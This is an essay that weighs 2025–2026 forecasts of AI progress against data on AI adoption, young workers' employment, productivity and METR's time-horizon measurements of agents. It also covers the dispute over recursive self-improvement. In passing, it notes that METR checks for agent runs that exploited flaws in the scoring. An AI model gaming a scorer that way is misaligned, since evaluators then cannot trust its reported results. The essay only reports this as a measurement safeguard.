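The first two forecasts are worded so cautiously that neither would be wrong if the opposite happened. The signatories called it only "possible" that a single model, without special tuning, would beat experts on every benchmark in an ambitious list that includes Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard academic questions) and SWE-bench. They also wrote that none of them would be "that surprised" if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris in 2029.

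In their statement in Asterisk, both sides predicted that the world in early 2029 will probably look much as it did in 2025, with most people still employed and AIs unable to discover new science independently. By the time *AI is Not Normal Technology* appeared in 2026, an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. If mathematics counts as science, the last part of the prediction had failed by then, and both sides were wrong. They also agreed that AI would not work alone for long periods before strong AGI. This can be checked against measurements of agents' time horizons.

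Saturated benchmarks and bookings botched by AI agents in 2026 fit AI 2027 and the view of AI as a normal technology about equally well. A moderate speed-up of AI research also fits both. The two views conflict mainly over what happens as AI gets close to automating all of that research, when Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data to become an obstacle.

### The exception for recursive self-improvement

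Narayanan gave a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul on 9 July 2026. He said the framework was correct and useful "unless and until" a discontinuity occurred, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves AI.

One objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the hardest test of their thesis if they set aside AI self-improvement. The AI 2027 team already agrees that AI is a fairly normal technology before strong AGI, and its case for abrupt change depends on self-improvement. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project argued that self-improvement would produce models capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about what AI can't do irrelevant.

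Narayanan answered that self-improvement probably wouldn't cause the discontinuity. He treats self-improving AI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate kinds of progress, none of which guarantees another. A company might announce self-improvement when its model had only tried many small changes to its own design and kept the ones that worked. Replacing the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI would be a much bigger achievement. He expects near-term self-improvement to help most with things a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, and much less with creativity, which nobody knows how to test well.

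He then argued that even much better models would meet obstacles outside the lab. Developing a medical treatment can require trials that last 10–15 years. Chaos makes it impossible to predict the weather precisely a year ahead, however intelligent the forecaster. Most businesses still have to connect models to old systems, supply knowledge that nobody has written down, and get regulations changed. Narayanan expects this work to take a couple of decades, and to happen even if models stop improving.

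Narayanan's answer can be tested, because it predicts that the economy will change only gradually even if AI automates its own research, and he will have been right about something very important if that happens. If the economy changes abruptly instead, his view will have failed, and the words "unless and until" shouldn't count as an excuse. He and Kapoor roughly accepted this in September 2025, when they wrote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement was achieved.

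Narayanan's argument about outside obstacles is stronger for medicine than for AI research. A drug trial needs patients and years of waiting, while a company can test many changes to a model in its own data centers. The self-improvement loop in AI 2027 relies on that kind of in-house testing, so his case also depends on his argument about creativity. In September 2025 he and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to self-improvement, but by July 2026 he called it achievable in the lab and was asking what would follow if it came within a year. He still forecast gradual economic change.

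The argument about creativity is the easier of the two to test soon, and Narayanan acknowledged that his ideas about it were only hypotheses. His team gives AI agents a few thousand dollars and a machine learning problem that human researchers have already worked on but not yet published. The agents therefore can't look up the answer, and the researchers know the problem well enough to judge the work. The team picks open-ended problems so that the agents must use judgment as well as write code. If the agents do well, it will be much harder for Narayanan to argue that self-improvement would only make AI faster and more efficient.

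## Did adoption, jobs and growth follow the slow-diffusion forecast?

Narayanan's forecast of gradual economic change is easier to check than his ideas about creativity, because economists already measure AI use, jobs and output. By late 2026 most working-age Americans used generative AI, and the largest AI company was earning far more than AI 2027 had predicted. But AI helped with only about a twentieth of all working hours, and it had barely affected national employment or productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor expected small economic effects this early. AI 2027 also predicted little economic disruption in 2026 beyond a bad job market for junior programmers.

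### How many people and firms use AI?

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the survey that Narayanan and Kapoor relied on for their adoption figures. It polls Americans aged 18 to 64 online and is weighted to represent the whole country. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* reports that the share of adults using generative AI rose from about 40% in August 2024 to 60.8% two years later, and that 40.5% of people with jobs used it for work. The tracker also calculates that generative AI reached a similar level of use at work in a third of the time personal computers took.

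The US Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a group of 1.2 million, so each business answers about once every twelve weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In September 2023, 3.7% of firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The economist Alex Tabarrok put the figure at about 10% by late 2025 (2026, *AI and Employment*).

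In November 2025 the Bureau started asking whether firms used AI in "any of its business functions", and the share of firms reporting AI use rose at once to about 17%. Almost all of that jump came from the new wording, because a firm that used AI only to write job advertisements could now say yes. Figures from before and after the change therefore can't be compared, but the share has kept rising since. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts it at 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026. If it kept rising at that rate, half of all firms would use AI by late 2029. A straight line is a crude way to forecast adoption, but it suggests that reaching that level would take years rather than decades, at least if adoption means using AI at all.

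The latest results are a little harder to interpret because the survey's wording changed. An executive order renamed AI "Super Intelligence", and from 19 October 2026 the Bureau used that term in its questions, with a note that it used to be called AI. The share of firms using it was 24.2% in the first survey with the new wording and 25.0% in the next. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported that 13.9% of firms were unsure whether they used it, more than before, but nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase.

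Most American firms are small, so the share of firms using AI understates the share of workers whose employers use it. In Willison's averages of the six surveys up to early October, 40.7% of companies with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21–24% of those with fewer than 50. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, put use at 18% of firms around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees.

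Other sources give much higher figures. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026, but that figure comes from customers of Ramp, a payments company, who may not be typical American businesses. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. An executive asked about a whole company is probably more likely to say yes than a business owner asked about the past two weeks. People can therefore accurately quote 69% to show that adoption is fast or 25% to show that it is slow.

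Firms have become fairly good at predicting their own AI adoption, which has grown more or less steadily, as they expected. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's account of a government working paper. In 2023 firms expected the share to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in surveys between December and May, 20–23% of businesses expected to use AI in the following six months. Actual use in October was slightly above that range.

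### Why wide use can be shallow

Someone who has a chatbot tidy up one email a week and a programmer who works with AI all day both count as users. The same survey of working-age Americans therefore also includes questions about how many hours people use AI and how much time it saves them.

| Share of US workers or working hours | Start of series | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
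| Working hours in which AI helped | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Working hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

These figures come from FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. If weekly users account for nearly all the hours, the average user spends 16% of working time using AI (6.3/39.2), or about six and a half hours in a 40-hour week. By workers' own estimates, which may well be too high, each hour of use saves roughly 20 minutes (2.2/6.3 ≈ 0.35).

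Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that most members of a forecasting panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the real figure was 5.7%. The survey had already measured 4.1% when its series began. If the forecasters had the same measure in mind, they were predicting no growth, so their error is not surprising.

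The miss is weak evidence against very slow diffusion, because 5.7% is still a small share of work. It is also unclear how much the share has grown since. The tracker puts the share of working hours spent using generative AI at 5.3% in August 2026, below both the 5.7% and the 6.3%. Some of the gap is probably noise or a difference in how the figures were calculated. Todd had forecast 12% by 2027 and thought in October that this could still be on track, but the share would have to double.

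Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. At least half use it in only 40% of occupations, according to the St. Louis Fed's summary of the research, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). The drop is much steeper for individual tasks. In more than 40% of tasks, at least a fifth of the people who do the task use AI for it, but at least half do so in less than 3% of tasks.

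People who do nearly the same work differ a lot in whether they use AI. If the models' abilities were the only obstacle, people with the same tasks would probably make similar choices. This variation supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people need time to learn what a new tool is good for. Another possible explanation is that AI saves so little time on many tasks that using it is a matter of taste. Executives don't use it much more deeply. More than two thirds of those Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI regularly, but their average use was an hour and a half a week.

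The historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026) called the pattern of AI adoption so far "totally normal, and boring even" in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*. In his account, a few enthusiasts show others what a tool can do, and most people wait until it is obviously useful and easy to use. He describes well how people take up AI, but not how long they should take. Adoption could follow his steps in five years or in thirty, and he gives no figure that would have counted as abnormal.

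### Revenue grew faster than AI 2027 predicted

Revenue is the measure that AI 2027 underestimated. The figures below are annualized, meaning they show what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027: largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
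| Todd: leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Open, but he thinks it may be too high |

According to Todd, Anthropic's revenue was about 70% above what AI 2027 had predicted for the market leader, even though overall progress was slower than the scenario predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't forecast revenue, so they have no figure to compare with Anthropic's.

Does fast revenue count against slow diffusion? I would be odd to say that it doesn't matter.

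The spending is some evidence of faster diffusion. A company that keeps paying for AI has adopted it more fully than one that has only tried it, and businesses would be unlikely to spend this much so soon if they needed decades to find uses for it.

There are two reasons not to read too much into the $100 billion figure. It is only about 0.3% of a US economy worth a little over $30 trillion, and some of the money comes from other countries. A few heavy users can also account for a lot of the spending. A programmer who runs several agents all day can cost an employer many times as much as a colleague with a chatbot subscription. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI developers now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output, while most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

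The AI 2027 team has started using revenue as one of three ways to estimate when AI will automate coding, alongside time horizons and uplift (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). There is reason for caution about this method because revenue was well above the AI 2027 scenario's forecast while capabilities were below it. A given amount of revenue therefore evidently corresponds to a less capable AI than the team assumed in 2025.

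### Have jobs started to disappear?

AI's effects on the US labor market were small and somewhat mixed, according to Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026. Neither side had predicted mass unemployment by this date, so its absence is mainly evidence against other people who did predict it.

Firms report that AI has hardly affected their employment. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI changed their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% said AI had increased it, 2.0% said it had reduced it and 95.7% reported no change, Tabarrok notes. The answers two years earlier were almost the same. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues also saw no effect on jobs over three years. But managers may not count a vacancy they never advertised as a job lost to AI.

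The best evidence that AI has affected jobs concerns people at the start of their careers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP payroll records covering millions of workers to compare 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations where AI can do much of the work with those in other occupations. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

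Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing existing ones. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising where workers mainly use AI to help them do the job. Employment of young people also fell in jobs that depend on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, while employment of experienced workers rose in jobs that depend on practice.

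Other changes in the job market after 2022 might explain the gap. Interest rates rose, technology companies stopped hiring after a boom, and remote work changed who gets hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the gap when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations and allowed for interest rates and remote work. It also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. A return to normal after the pandemic doesn't explain the gap well either, because young workers in exposed jobs were already roughly back to their pre-pandemic position by November 2022.

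Education is a stronger alternative explanation, since the gap shrinks once the researchers account for it. Some of the differences in trend also began before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring depend heavily on how the researchers set up the analysis. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list these problems and don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. Exposure also measures what AI could do in an occupation, and Bick and colleagues found that it explains only part of who actually uses AI. It seems likely that AI has reduced hiring of some young people, but probably by less than 19%.

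Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022, according to a review by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. In an earlier study from Denmark, however, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours. Their paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records of both.

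The Danish study has the advantage of measuring who actually used AI, but it covers the first two years after ChatGPT's release, before coding agents became common. A drop in hiring is also hard to see in the pay of people who already have jobs. The study is good evidence that early chatbots changed little, but much weaker evidence about 2026.

AI 2027 gets some credit for predicting trouble specifically for junior software engineers by late 2026. The American data suggest a milder problem that extends beyond software. Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no widespread loss of jobs. But if AI caused even half of a gap like this, that would be a fairly quick effect for a technology that is supposed to take decades to spread.

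### Has AI made the economy grow faster?

US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues think the rise mostly reflects things that began before generative AI spread. They judge AI's effect on total productivity to be small so far, but expect it to be large and lasting eventually. Alex Imas reads the figures differently. He had written that productivity gains in individual studies were not yet visible in national statistics, but changed his mind after a large upward revision to the data in March 2026 (Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*).

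The timing favors Carollo and colleagues, since AI can't have caused an increase that started before people used it. AI could still be helping to sustain the increase, and time savings give a rough idea of how much. In FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the share of working hours saved rose from 1.62% in early 2025 to 2.16% in early 2026. If workers had turned all of that extra time into output, it would have added about half a percentage point to productivity over the year. They probably didn't, and productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next, so a real effect of this size could easily go undetected.

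Measures of time savings may also miss some of AI's benefit. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that the gains seemed to come more from new products and higher demand than from lower costs. But the executives thought AI had raised productivity by more than the measured figures showed, so their impressions aren't a safe substitute for the statistics.

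Total economic growth is an even worse test, because building a data center adds to GDP even if nobody finds a good use for it. Carollo and colleagues describe a steep rise in this investment, large enough to push up the price of memory chips and add to inflation. Strong growth in 2026 might therefore show only that companies believed AI would be valuable. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) proposes watching whether the effects spread from investment to jobs and productivity, and reports limited signs of this so far.

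### Which data could separate the two views?

A calm economy in 2026 was likely under both AI 2027 and the slow-diffusion forecast, so it is weak evidence for either. Stronger evidence would come from measures on which the two forecasts will diverge if the events in AI 2027's later chapters start to happen.

| Measure | Level in 2026 | Would favor slow diffusion | Would favor AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
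| Working hours with AI | 5–6% | A rise of a point or two a year | Several doublings in a few years |
| Employment gap | 19% at ages 22–25, none for experienced workers | It stays limited to beginners | It spreads to experienced workers |
| Productivity | Small effect | Gains of about half a point a year | Growth far above its historical range |

Neither side has agreed to these thresholds, but results that crossed them would be hard to explain away. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues in effect forecast slow diffusion. They expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over three years, or a little under half a point a year, and to reduce employment by 0.7%.

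Even these measures will take time to show which view is right, because in AI 2027 one company automates its own research before most of the economy has changed. Unremarkable employment and productivity figures for 2027 would therefore be consistent with both views, and economic statistics might not begin to show that AI 2027 was right until after its most important predictions had come true.

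## Did the length of tasks that agents can complete stop growing?

A takeoff would show up late in economic statistics, but tests of AI agents should show much sooner whether progress has stalled. Progress continued on the best-known measure, METR's time horizon, although several critics thought in 2025 that it had stalled or soon would. In early 2025, the best agents had about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour. By November 2026, they had about the same chance of completing one that takes a working week.

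### What the plateau forecasters wrote

Thane Ruthenis (2025) published the most detailed plateau forecast, *A Bear Case*, on the web forum LessWrong on 5 March 2025, four weeks before AI 2027. Ruthenis expected larger models to keep improving, but with "steep diminishing returns" and in ways that had less and less to do with general intelligence. GPT-5 would be a smaller step up from GPT-4.5 than GPT-4.5 had been from GPT-4. Later generations, up to GPT-6, would bring "meaningless benchmark jumps, but nothing paradigm-shifting".

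Ruthenis was especially doubtful about agents. To act on its own, a model has to keep working toward its goal after the task becomes much more complicated than the patterns it memorized in training. Ruthenis thought models were still as "terrible" at this as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and that coding agents broke down once a program became complex enough. Ruthenis expected that memorizing more patterns would make them useful for "marginally more tasks".

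In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis also expected the case for rival views to "evaporate by this year's end", meaning the end of 2025. Ruthenis predicted that by the 2030s language models would be very useful tools but would not have led to AGI, and allowed that the other predictions might no longer hold if AI solved mathematics.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes for the New Yorker, reached a much larger audience in August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5. The subtitle of his essay *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* presented GPT-5 as the latest sign that progress on language models "has stalled". Newport asked readers to consider a near future in which AI "might not get much better than this" (quoted on the weblog onfocus (2025)). Later that month he discussed the idea on public radio, where the host introduced the segment by asking whether AI had hit a ceiling (WUSF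 (2025)).

Newport's forecast is harder to score than Ruthenis's because Newport posed it as a question, without a probability or a date. But someone reading it would reasonably have expected the models of 2026 to be only a little better than GPT-5.

### How METR measures a time horizon

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they try to finish each task as fast as they can. The length of a task is their geometric mean time across successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it exploited a flaw in the scoring.

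METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. Because the curve uses the logarithm of task length, going from one hour to two counts as the same distance as going from ten hours to twenty. The chance of success can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

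In METR's first result for GPT-5, for example, the success curve crossed 80% at 25 minutes and 50% at 2 hours 17 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong thread. Those two points make b about 0.8, which implies that GPT-5 would still complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks. An agent's success rate therefore falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at the horizon.

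The horizon measures how hard a task is, and has little to do with how long an agent runs. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people do. METR counts only work that nobody can easily split up, so a thousand one-hour math problems still count as one-hour tasks. The people METR times are new to the project, and someone who already knew the code would often need less time.

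### From seven months to under four

METR published its first results in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of the test, which had 228 tasks instead of 170, and used it to measure 14 models again. These are some of the new estimates.

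| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |

The length of tasks that agents can complete has doubled every 196 days since 2019. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

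About half of the drop in doubling time from 196 days to 131 came from starting the count later, and the other half came from the new tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. METR thought the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

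On 20 November 2026 METR updated the test again, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially, though models did worse on work that needs judgment than on coding. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cited the news site The Information as reporting that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

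Small differences in doubling time add up quickly. A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | A 5-hour horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (March 2025) | 3.3 times | 16 hours |
| About 4 months (January 2026) | 8 times | 40 hours |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 10 times | 50 hours |

With the unrounded 131 days, task length would grow a little less, about 7 times, to about 35 hours. At the 89-day rate it would grow 17 times, to 86 hours, but that rate is based on fewer models.

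The models released since then allow a rough check. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. If a working week is 40 hours, the best horizon grew about 7.5 times in the following year, doubling about every four months. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is too rough to distinguish a doubling time of 3.6 months from one of 4.3. But a return to doubling every seven months is unlikely, since that would have produced a horizon of about 17 hours.

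### A forecaster who expected growth and still guessed too low

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, never predicted a plateau. On 14 January 2026, she forecast that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours (her median), with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) sets out her reasoning, which was close to the first row of the table above. The best model could then handle five-hour tasks, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised the figure to 24 because growth might recently have sped up.

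Five weeks later METR published an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Anthropic had released the model only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. On 5 March Cotra wrote that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative".

An interval that wide is poor evidence on its own, and Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. She gave more weight to Opus 4.6's results on the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's suite with estimated lengths above eight hours. It solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. Agents had also written a C compiler and done other precisely specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She now guessed that the time horizon would be more than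 100 hours at the end of 2026.

By November, Cotra's January forecast looked better than she had feared. A horizon of 40 hours is well above her January median, but it is right at her 80th percentile and less than half of her March guess. Neither comparison is exact, because METR changed its tasks in between and hasn't measured every recent model. Still, it seems that Cotra relied too much on the long-run trend in January and may have overcorrected in March after one fast release.

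She also wondered whether the idea of a time horizon stops making sense beyond a few weeks. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failed test, because each step depends on the one before, but a team can plan a month-long project, divide the work and finish sooner than one person could. If most long projects are made up of shorter ones, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to run projects of almost any size, with some agents managing others.

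Cotra doubted that this would fully work, since splitting up a six-month project cleanly might take two months. One of her colleagues suggested measuring the time a team of people needs instead. But if she is even partly right, going from one week to one year could be much easier than it looks from the numbers, and assuming a steady doubling time would understate progress.

### Could the measure be hiding a plateau?

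METR's estimates become less certain as models improve, because few of its tasks are hard enough to challenge the best models. Version 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, METR has few left for finding the length at which the model's success rate would drop to half. In April 2026 the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the "most famous chart in AI might be obsolete soon". In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longer tasks in the November update should help.

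Errors in METR's task lengths would affect models' time horizons much more than the growth rate of those horizons. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend could still be inaccurate if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data.

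In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian analyzed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He found that difficulty is almost flat across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

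By METR's estimates, the best models were in that easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so Fithian's result is a good reason to distrust part of the apparent acceleration since 2023. But it doesn't support the plateau forecasts, which were about what would happen after early 2025, when the best horizon was already around an hour. The growth since then has been in the range where Fithian found that difficulty rises with task length roughly as METR assumes.

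*General capability* (Lewis 2026) makes a more general objection, that no measure of AI has units like degrees Celsius, which represent the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer. Without such units, we can't use a chart of horizons to establish that AI's ability is growing exponentially, or a chart of some other benchmark to establish that it has stopped growing. If this is right, "doubling every four months" describes tasks, and we can infer little about intelligence from it. But to reject a plateau we only need to know that newer models can do things that older ones couldn't, and the count of solved tasks is enough for that.

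The most serious limitation is that the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check their answers. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objected to people treating the chart as a sign that AI would soon replace a large share of office workers. That objection is fair, and METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs.

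### Which forecasts failed?

Newport's claim in the New Yorker that progress had stalled by August 2025 was wrong when it was published. Eight days later, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the length of tasks agents could complete had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and about every 210 historically.

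Greenblatt's post also helps explain why GPT-5 disappointed people. He had seen reasonable arguments for much faster progress, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by that August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes on the test METR used then, up from 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 four months earlier, which was in line with the existing trend. Newport seems to have wrongly concluded that there was no progress because there was no leap, and the results for Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra make that mistake much clearer.

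Ruthenis's prediction about coding agents failed too. The horizon grew more than fivefold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Ruthenis had cited as fitting the forecast, and Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later. Rival views had not disappeared by the end of 2025. A defender could dismiss the growth in the horizon because Ruthenis had predicted meaningless benchmark jumps and had already criticized METR's tasks as unrealistically tidy. But agents also built working compilers, which are real programs complex enough that the agents Ruthenis described in March 2025 should have failed to build them.

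Ruthenis also predicted that reports of AI making discoveries on its own would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. This was wrong in mathematics, where AI has settled open problems, including the discrete-geometry conjecture that an OpenAI model disproved. Ruthenis had said that solving mathematics might invalidate the other predictions, so results like this should reduce confidence in the rest of *A Bear Case*.

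Another of Ruthenis's claims has held up much better. Ruthenis expected the benefits of reinforcement learning to "not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". Companies now rely heavily on this kind of training, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that succeed. Code and proofs are easy to verify, so the rapid progress on them fits the claim, as do the weaker results on judgment in METR's November update. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used company data to make a related argument that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than the benchmark implies and are growing more slowly.

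Two of the skeptics' forecasts are still open. Ruthenis's forecast that language models won't lead to AGI extends years into the future. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. That depends on how much AI speeds up research, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

People who doubted AI 2027's speed without predicting a plateau did better. In August 2025 a commenter in *tdko's Shortform* pointed out that AI 2027's graph required an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year, and couldn't see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon by then. The commenter was very probably right, because by METR's estimates the best 50% horizon grew by a factor of only 1.5 to 2.1 between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, depending on the version of the test.

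A plateau could still come later. Growth that will eventually level off looks almost exactly like exponential growth in its early stages, and METR says that small changes in the data at that point would produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. METR hasn't fitted a curve that levels off because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. The trend up to November 2026 is therefore strong evidence against a plateau in 2025 or 2026, but much weaker evidence against one in 2028.

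## Did agents stay too unreliable for real work?

An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a week-long task fails half the time, and few employers would keep a person with that record. Several critics expected agents to stay unreliable even if they kept taking on harder tasks. They were too pessimistic about programming, where agents finished some projects that would take a person weeks or months, but mostly right about work that takes judgment.

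### Forecasts about agents at work

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. A year later, Newport argued in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that this had not happened, and that Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, had no equivalent for other kinds of work. In one case, ChatGPT agent spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website. Newport concluded that nobody knew how to build the digital employees that AI companies had promised.

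Newport was right that agents were unreliable in 2025. But AI 2027 also predicted that agents would bungle simple errands that year, so their failures count much more against the companies' advertising than against the scenario. Newport also declared an end to reacting to predictions, so there is no 2026 forecast from him to score.

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy forecast a decade of agents on the Dwarkesh Podcast, explaining that they couldn't yet learn continually or use a computer well. After years of working on self-driving cars at Tesla, he thought of reliability as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached the first nine, and each further nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. He had also found coding agents of little help on nanochat, a small program for training a chatbot, because its code was too unusual.

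Karpathy soon changed his mind about programming. In a February 2026 post on X, he wrote that coding agents basically hadn't worked before December and basically had since. He added that they still needed direction and oversight, and did best on well-specified tasks with testable results. This suggests that he was too pessimistic about the field he knew best. It doesn't refute his forecast that agents would take a decade, since he had in mind something like an employee and never said how soon coding agents would become useful.

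In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's team tried to measure reliability directly. Narayanan says the aim was to understand what matters for real-world use besides capability. The team tested four things: whether agents get the same result when they repeat a task, cope with small changes in conditions, give some warning of when they will fail, and avoid serious harm when they do. Across more than a dozen models, large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. This supports the normal-technology view, although the paper came out in February, before the most capable models of 2026.

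### Why a long horizon doesn't guarantee reliable work

One explanation for agents' failures on long tasks is that every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. In METR's first report on time horizons, Kwa and colleagues observed that agents often seemed to have the skills for each step but struggled to string many steps together.

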